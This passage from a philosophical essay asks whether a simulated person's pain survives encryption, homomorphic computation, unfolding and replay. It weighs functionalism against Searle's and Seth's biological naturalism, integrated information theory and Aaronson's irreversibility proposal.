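We can encrypt a state of the three-unit network by XORing it with a key, so that each 1 in the key flips a digit and each 0 leaves it alone. With the key 011, the state 100 becomes 111. If we encrypt all seven states with this key and then lose it, we can try all eight possible keys. Only the right one gives a history that follows the update rule, since the other seven give histories that break it at every step. The encrypted record therefore still determines a single history. The same is true of John's record in case D, although AES has at least 2^128 possible keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many for anyone to try.

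Now suppose we use a new random three-digit key for each state, or 21 digits in all. The encrypted record could then decrypt to any of the network's eight possible histories, including the one that stays at 000 forever. In John's case, the same bytes would decrypt to ten seconds of agony or ten seconds on a beach, depending on the key.

We can also move gradually between the two. If an 18-digit key covers six states and we reuse its first three digits for the seventh, only one history fits. Replacing the reused digits with new random ones, one at a time, raises that number to two, then four, then eight. A commenter on the post describes the same continuum for a brain. With a very short key, an observer can tell that the record shows a brain in pain. As the key gets longer, telling this becomes impractical, and eventually a happy brain probably fits the record too.

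By the standard of the short guide, case D is still a record of John's pain, because a 16-byte key is enough to recover it. Case E is like the rock, because the pad supplies everything that makes the record about John. A standard based on readability would treat the two cases alike. It would also imply that John's pain could start when someone found the key to case D on a scrap of paper, which is hard to believe because finding the key changes nothing in the machine.

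Another commenter suggests that the mind belongs to the encrypted bits and the key together, so deleting either one deletes the mind. The commenter makes an exception for a short key, because a long enough search would find it again.

### Computing on encrypted data

Cases D and E are replays, so people who think experience needs live causation will say that John feels nothing in either. They can't say this so easily about a simulation run under fully homomorphic encryption, which the cryptographer Craig Gentry discovered. It allows a computer to do any calculation on encrypted data without ever decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read it.

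The network's rule allows a very simple version. The key 011 encrypts the state 100 as 111. The computer applies the ordinary rule to 111 and gets 011, while the person with the key applies the rule to the key and gets 001. XORing 011 with 001 gives 010, the correct state after 100, although the computer never held 100 or 010. If someone interferes by flipping an encrypted digit, the decrypted history changes just as the rule requires. This method works only because the rule is linear, but Gentry's method also handles nonlinear rules, so in principle it could run a brain.

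Aaronson describes a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker, in which someone homomorphically encrypts a simulation of your brain and hides the only key in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer seems to be turning random strings into other random strings. Aaronson asks whether it would be producing your consciousness.

In the small network, a computer that goes from 111 to 011 is running both an encrypted simulation that started from 100 and an ordinary one that started from 111. With other keys, it is running each of the other histories. A commenter on the John Smith post considers a key long enough for one encrypted computation to fit every possible state of the simulated world. The commenter concludes that either encrypted people are conscious and a manageable amount of computing creates exponentially many of them, or only some are conscious and the rest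 are zombies, or encrypted John has no experience at all. A short key avoids most of this problem because, as in case D, very few of the alternative histories fit.

### An argument in eleven steps

*Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (jessicata, 2025) turns Drucker's case into an argument that mental facts go beyond what anyone could efficiently work out from physics. The argument has ten premises, with at least one way to reject each, and ends with a choice between three conclusions.

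| Step | Claim | How to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A finished physics would describe every possible physical state of the universe | Doubt that physics could be finished even in principle, or hold certain religious beliefs |
| 2 | Minds have real mental states, such as beliefs | Deny that there are any mental states |
| 3 | A complete reality determines both the physical and the mental facts | Doubt that there is such a reality |
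| 4 | Each possible physical state goes with exactly one mental state | Believe that souls, ghosts or other influences from outside physics affect minds |
| 5 | A digital computer can be conscious | Believe that brains do something no computer can, or that only organic matter can be conscious |
| 6 | Homomorphic encryption can resist any computer that physics allows | Believe that some physically possible computer could break it quickly |
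| 7 | An encrypted mind is conscious if the key is nearby | Accept digital minds but not encrypted ones |
| 8 | Moving the key up to a light-year away changes nothing | Believe that consciousness stops at a particular centimetre, or fades with distance |
| 9 | Destroying the distant key changes nothing | Believe that consciousness depends on remote events that make no physical difference to the machine |
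| 10 | The encrypted mind knows things that nobody could efficiently work out from the physical facts | Let mental states depend on the distant past, or doubt that this mind really knows anything |

Step 7 is the most persuasive part of the argument. Suppose a company encrypts its simulated workers and decrypts only their finished work, which might include papers about consciousness. jessicata doubts that adding a layer of encryption would let the company get all that thinking done without any experience occurring. This is persuasive to anyone who already accepts step 5. If the company encrypts each bit separately, each value in the simulated brain still has its own place in the machine and affects the values that follow.

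Step 8 is a sorites argument with nearly 10^18 moves of one centimetre each. It is stronger than the argument about loading John's states, because moving the key changes nothing inside the machine. Step 9 assumes that your experience can't depend on an event a light-year away that you can't observe. If such a dependence affected your behaviour, it would allow faster-than-light communication.

In step 10, the encrypted person might know the decryption key, or the answer to a problem that no physically possible computer could solve in a reasonable time. An observer who knew the position of every particle could not efficiently discover what that person was thinking. jessicata then asks whether an observer who knew the whole of reality could do better, and offers three possibilities:

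- **Mind exceeds reality.** Even someone who knew everything real, and had all the computing power that reality allows, couldn't efficiently work out what the encrypted person experiences.
- **Reality computes more than physics.** Our universe might, for example, be a simulation inside another universe with more powerful computers.
- **Reality contains more information than physics.** High-level facts, such as facts about minds, might exist alongside the physical ones.

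jessicata admits to not knowing what to think, but favours extra computing power or extra information over the idea that mind exceeds reality. Either would mean that strict physicalism is false.

The commenter J Bostock finds the first possibility the most intuitive, and sees no reason why someone who knows the physical state of a brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. This seems right, because a large number has definite prime factors even if nobody can find them quickly, and the physical facts could settle what an encrypted mind is thinking in the same way. jessicata worries that producing the experience would then take an extra computation that has nowhere in reality to happen. But a physicalist can reply that the encrypted machine has already done all the computing required for the experience, and that only an outsider who wants to find out about it needs to do more.

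In a closing note, jessicata says the problem of the rock is also relevant to encrypted minds, and mentions the philosopher Jeff Buechner's proposal to allow only computationally realistic interpretations. The proposal would exclude the rock, but it might also exclude the encrypted mind, because no realistic computation could find that mind without the key. Limiting the length of the guide would keep the encrypted mind if the key was short.

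Even if Drucker's encrypted brain is conscious, a recording may not be. The encrypted machine computes each state from the previous one and responds to interference, so people who think experience needs live causation can accept that it is conscious and still deny that a replay is. One commenter on the John Smith post takes roughly this position. They find it hard to believe that streaming saved states could produce consciousness, but are unsure whether a homomorphically encrypted simulation could.

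### No boundary to find

People who think nothing is lost agree with gradualists that there is no sharp boundary between the ordinary run and the replay. But they think this is because John is definitely in pain in all 100,001 cases, and it hurts just as much in each. If they are right, the lack of a boundary doesn't support the idea that consciousness comes in degrees or has borderline cases.

Anyone who thinks the recording is conscious but random bytes and rocks are not must also explain where the experience goes as the operators lengthen the encryption key or move John's states into the playbook, and may have to become a gradualist about these changes. Moravec avoids this problem by accepting that the rock is conscious too, but this implies that recording John's pain adds no suffering that wasn't already there.

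## The view that the simulation was never conscious

Anyone who finds it absurd that a rock or a disk could be in pain can run the argument backwards, starting from the premise that the replay feels nothing and concluding that John Smith felt no pain in the first run either. On this reading, the series refutes computational functionalism. Bishop argued in much the same way when he deleted his robot's unused branches one at a time.

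Most people who reject the first premise have a separate theory of what experience needs, and think an ordinary computer lacks it.

### The brain's causal powers

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the book prescribes, and returns excellent answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding, and he thought the same about consciousness. On his view, which he called biological naturalism, brains produce experience through their particular causal powers, and other hardware running a program need not have those powers.

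The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, compares simulating a brain with simulating a storm: "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer". One reply is that simulated rain might feel wet to simulated people. Seth rightly answers that this assumes a computation can produce a feeling, which is the point in dispute. But his comparison also assumes that simulating pain, like simulating rain, doesn't produce the real thing. Some simulations do, since a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add, and Seth accepts that simulating a computation can amount to performing it. The comparison will therefore persuade only people who already think that pain is not like addition in this respect.

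For Searle, the operators' alterations make no difference to whether the simulation is conscious. A rerun, a replay, a Hashlife jump and a simulation spread over a thousand machines all manipulate symbols, and none of them has a brain's causal powers. But Aaronson complains that Searle doesn't say what these powers are. That omission matters when the hardware is alive, as in Gidon, Aru and Larkum's replay, where a clamp sets each neuron's voltage but leaves its chemistry intact. Searle's view doesn't settle whether such a brain still has the right powers.

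As Chandaria and colleagues point out, his view allows that some material other than flesh might in principle have the same powers, and so be conscious. We can therefore read biological naturalism as a non-computational kind of functionalism.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, is more specific about which physical systems are conscious. Tononi starts from features of experience, such as that each experience is unified and definite. For example, we don't see the left and right halves of a page in two separate experiences, and each experience contains some things and leaves out others. He then asks what a physical system must be like to match these features.

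His answer depends on how a system's parts affect one another. Roughly, we cut the system in two where the cut does the least damage, then measure how much less its present state determines about its past and future. This difference is called Φ (phi). If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and there is no single system to be conscious.

We then compare overlapping candidates, such as the visual cortex, the whole brain, and the brain together with the spinal cord. Only the candidate with the highest Φ is conscious. Consciousness can therefore come in degrees, but each conscious system has a definite border.

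Suppose we build the three-unit network from three physical logic gates, with a wire wherever one unit's rule depends on another unit. We can divide the network in two in three ways, and each division cuts wires running in both directions. Separating c from a and b, for example, cuts the wire from b to c and the wire from c to a. The network can therefore have a Φ above zero.

On an ordinary computer, the three values are stored in memory cells that don't act on one another directly. A processor fetches them, works out the new values and writes them back. Its wiring is the same whether it is simulating John's brain or adding up a company's accounts. In 2024 Graham Findlay and colleagues applied IIT to a very small computer that simulated a network of a few logic gates. The computer reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly but did not form the same integrated system.

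On this theory, John's first run contains none of his experience, and neither does any rerun or replay on the same machine. Small pieces of the circuitry might have a tiny Φ of their own, but this would have nothing to do with John. The answer could change if the operators built a separate physical part for every neuron and wired the parts together as in his brain. According to Seth, IIT allows consciousness in any material, living or not, that has the right kind of physical feedback.

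On such hardware, the alterations would matter. Splitting the brain between two machines could leave two separate systems if the machines had too little influence on each other through the cable. Skipping states would require different wiring. In a physical circuit for the two-step rule, a receives input from a and b, b from b and c, and c from a, so the parts affect one another differently than in the original circuit. IIT would then attribute a different experience to the two-step circuit, even when both circuits were in the same state.

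A well-known objection is that IIT also implies that some systems are conscious when nobody expects them to be. Aaronson pointed out in a separate 2014 blog post that a large enough arrangement of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing we would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that a grid of this sort would be conscious.

### Unfolding a network

In 2019 the neuroscientist Adrien Doerig and colleagues published an objection to IIT called the unfolding argument. A network with feedback uses the same units at every step. We can unfold it by giving each step its own set of units. For seven steps of the three-unit network, we need eight rows of three units, or 24 in all. The first row holds the starting state, and each row sends signals only to the next. If a technician flips a unit in any row, the later rows change as the update rule requires. But no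 signal returns to an earlier unit, so Φ is zero.

We can use the same method to unfold a network that receives inputs, for any length of time we fix in advance. An unfolded copy of a person's brain would therefore press the same buttons and give the same reports as the original in every experiment of that length. Scientists depend on such responses to find out what people experience. If we trust the copy's reports as we trust the person's, IIT is false. If we don't, Doerig and colleagues argue, no experiment could support IIT's claim that only the original is conscious. Hoel's later argument about lookup tables has much the same structure.

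Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2020 that we can start from our own experience, which each of us knows directly, as well as from reports. Researchers can compare experience with brain structure in people, whose brains all contain feedback. If IIT passes enough of these tests, we can extend it to systems whose reports we have no independent reason to trust. Physicists likewise test a theory of gravity on planets before applying it to the inside of a black hole.

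This is a reasonable way to test part of the theory. Experiments on people could count against IIT, for example by showing that experience depends on different brain areas from the ones IIT identifies. But they could not distinguish IIT from a rival theory that made the same predictions about people but implied that the unfolded copy is conscious. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes the resulting dispute between the two camps as polarised and potentially unsolvable.

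IIT and the view that experience needs live causation also differ on the unfolded network. The network computes each state from the one before and responds correctly to interference, so it passes both of the causal tests that a replay fails. Someone who thinks passing those tests is sufficient for experience should say that an unfolded John is in pain, whereas IIT implies that he feels no more than a recording does.

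### Amplifying microscopic events

Aaronson suggests instead that a conscious system must continually and irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into large, stable records. Part of this process is decoherence, in which a delicate quantum state leaves traces in its surroundings until nobody could restore it. In our universe, some of those traces escape as light that nobody will ever be able to catch.

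He argues that if tiny quantum details inside a neuron can grow until they change what a person does, a reliable copy of that person would have to include those details. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out any general procedure for copying an unknown quantum state, so basic physics might make a conscious brain impossible to duplicate, or to predict even statistically. He doesn't claim that the brain is a quantum computer, and he sees no evidence that it processes information non-classically.

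Ordinary computers also give off heat and leave traces in their surroundings, but their designers make sure microscopic fluctuations don't alter the digits. Connecting a Geiger counter wouldn't help, because its clicks follow known statistics. Aaronson treats such noise as part of the environment a system observes, not part of the system.

Aaronson's proposal gives a direct reason to reject the first premise. The puzzle assumes that the operators can repeat John's simulation exactly, and on this proposal anything they can repeat exactly was never conscious. A replay and a lookup table would not be conscious for the same reason. The djinn's quantum simulation would not be conscious either if it stayed perfectly isolated and reversible. If the operators ran three versions of a brain on hardware that amplified its own fluctuations, they would create three conscious beings only if different microscopic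 events affected each version. It would not matter which planets the machines were on.

This account also changes how Case A looks, where torturers restore the living John so completely that it is as though nothing happened. To restore him exactly, they would have to gather up every trace his suffering had left in the world, including light already leaving the solar system.

Aaronson admits that this is speculative. He says he has no convincing argument for it from first principles, and recommends the idea because it would remove so many paradoxes at once. He offers it only as a necessary condition, and says he doesn't know what else a conscious system would need. We might have to wait billions of years to be certain whether a process was irreversible. If cosmologists found that our universe was a closed box in which all the scattered traces would eventually come back together, he would conclude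 that his proposal was wrong, not that nobody had ever been conscious. He would also give it up if tiny robots could routinely copy living brains and predict what they would do.

Aaronson's proposal excludes the strange cases largely because he chose it to do so. That is a legitimate way to find a hypothesis, but it gives us little reason to think that light escaping into space affects whether a burn hurts. In a later blog post, *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, he still suggests that human minds may be special because nobody can copy, predict or rewind them, while arguing against what he calls "meat chauvinism". A machine could also satisfy his condition, but only if nobody could repeat its run.

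### Living time and computer time

Seth uses "biological naturalism" more broadly than Searle, for the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. One of his reasons is that only the order of the steps matters in a standard digital computation. In "The Mythology of Conscious AI", which Gardels (2026) quotes at length in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, Seth writes that a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps and it would still be the same computation.

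A living brain can't pause as a simulation can, because its cells must constantly use energy and repair themselves to hold off decay, and its activity unfolds in continuous time. Seth also thinks that experience flows continuously rather than jumping between states. If he is right, the fact that the operators can pause John's simulation, slow it down or scatter it across galaxies shows that it was never the right kind of process for consciousness, so skipping or replaying its states would not remove any.

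*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who asks what would happen if we paused a computation for 1,000 years midway through an experience. The experience might stretch over the whole interval, or the person might feel nothing until the machine restarted. A functionalist can say that the person feels nothing during the pause and notices no gap afterwards. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* also describes a version of functionalism in which timing matters. In some real-time systems, a correct result that arrives too late counts as a failure, and functionalists could make correct timing part of the computation that consciousness requires. John's simulation would then be conscious only if it ran at the right speed, and long delays between distant machines would end his experience even though the simulation went through the same states.

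In *Pen & Paper Argument*, Vasco reposts an argument that replaces the computer with a person doing the sums by hand. If computation is enough for consciousness, a thousand years of arithmetic could produce one second of someone's experience. A commenter doesn't find this strange, because the brain of a traveller moving near the speed of light also seems to slow down when viewed from Earth. Vasco answers that nothing slows down from the traveller's point of view, and that a frozen brain would be a closer comparison.

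Seth is right about the physics, but a frozen brain has stopped, while the person doing the sums is still working. A better comparison would be a brain in which every process, including every chemical reaction, ran a million times slower in its own frame. Its events would keep their relative timing, as they do in a slow simulation, and it isn't obvious why the person whose brain it is would feel nothing. If slowness alone doesn't end experience, Seth's argument has to depend on continuity or on life itself.

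A system doesn't have to be alive to have continuous dynamics. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano also thinks that consciousness unfolds in continuous time and that digital computers therefore can't be conscious, but he allows that an artificial system with continuous dynamics might be.

Seth has a further argument that life matters for consciousness. He thinks that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, including those from inside the body, and that emotions and moods are predictions that help to keep the body alive. The work of staying alive goes on even within single cells. Some of a neuron's impulses may protect it from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so the same impulse could be part of both a thought and the cell's upkeep. Seth concludes that we probably can't separate what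 a brain does from what it is, the way we can separate a program from the computer that runs it.

This is a good objection to replacing neurons with chips that copy only their inputs and outputs. It works less well against John's simulation, because the grid can track his chemistry in as much detail as the programmers like. Seth can still say that simulated chemistry keeps nothing alive. A reader commenting on Gardels's article grants that brains may lack a clear division between hardware and software, but asks why consciousness should require the lack of one. Seth hopes that links between features of life and features of experience will eventually explain why, and he admits that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

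Godfrey-Smith (2025), in the published commentary *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological approach but thinks its heavy reliance on prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in another published commentary, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If so, they might explain what John's simulation lacks without showing that only a living thing could have it.

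### An unconscious man who complains of pain

All these views imply that the simulated John can cry out, describe his agony and puzzle over the nature of consciousness while feeling nothing. A commenter on Aaronson's talk objects that the cause of a simulated person's claim to be conscious would then have nothing to do with whether that person is conscious. Another commenter replies that we could use smoke machines to imitate a burning building, and the fire brigade would come, but real fires would still cause smoke. Pain could likewise cause a living man's cries even if something else causes the simulated man's.

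The example shows that the view is consistent. But a smoke machine works differently from a fire, whereas the simulation copies the activity of John's brain neuron by neuron. If the copied activity is enough to produce every cry, it is hard to see what pain contributed to the living man's cries. Schwitzgebel raises a related problem in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, where he asks us to picture two systems that learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well, although only one is conscious. Anyone who accepts this possibility has to deny that consciousness plays an important psychological role of its own.

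Aaronson answers that we could expose the simulated man by running a second copy of his code with the same inputs and random numbers. Both copies would give identical replies, and we could trace exactly how the computer produced each one. This would show that he was a program, but it would show that he feels nothing only if we already accept that no conscious being can be copied.

### New boundaries

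The backwards argument also applies to living brains, which is a good reason to distrust it. Gidon, Aru and Larkum's participant starts out as a conscious woman, and the scientists could attach their clamps one neuron at a time before scattering her brain. If we assume that the scattered neurons feel nothing and that no single small change could end her experience, the same reasoning implies that she was never conscious. But she was, so at least one of those assumptions is false, and the matching assumption about John's simulation may be false too. The series therefore can't refute functionalism on its own.

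People who deny that the simulation was conscious therefore avoid the original series but face others. We could start with the simulated John and replace his simulated neurons one at a time with living ones grown in a laboratory, until he had an entirely living brain. On Searle's view and on Seth's, experience must appear somewhere along the way. We can't use Searle's causal powers to determine where. Seth thinks there is a fact about whether something is conscious, but he leaves open what separates conscious living things from the rest, and what counts as living. He also says the line between simulating a mechanism and physically implementing it need not be sharp. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that we can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

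The first comment on Aaronson's talk raises the same difficulty for irreversibility. Suppose a perfectly isolated quantum computer is simulating a person, and a single photon escapes into space. It would be very odd if that photon made the person conscious. Aaronson agrees that one photon surely wouldn't matter, because it carries away so little information. But then two photons probably wouldn't matter either, and he doesn't say how many would.

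Another commenter, Daniel Freeman, describes a series of increasingly strong links between such a simulation and the outside world. At first, a random quantum event outside slightly disturbs one carbon atom in a simulated person's eye. Later, similar events warm the simulated room by one degree, then by ten. In the end, Freeman can talk to the simulated people through a monitor and a microphone. He would rather use Aaronson's idea to rank systems than to draw a sharp line between them, which would make the idea a form of gradualism.

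IIT does define where the border lies. Suppose, for illustration, that a whole brain has a Φ of 10 and each half would have a Φ of 6 on its own. If surgeons gradually weaken the connections between the halves, the Φ of the whole falls smoothly. According to IIT, one conscious subject is replaced by two as that value drops from 6.01 to 5.99.

Nobody could work out when this would happen in a real brain. There are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to divide a system of n parts in two, so even 300 parts give about 10^90 possible cuts to compare. The change would also be far greater than one would expect from the difference in Φ. The person whose experience had included everything on both sides would no longer exist, and each half would have its own experience.
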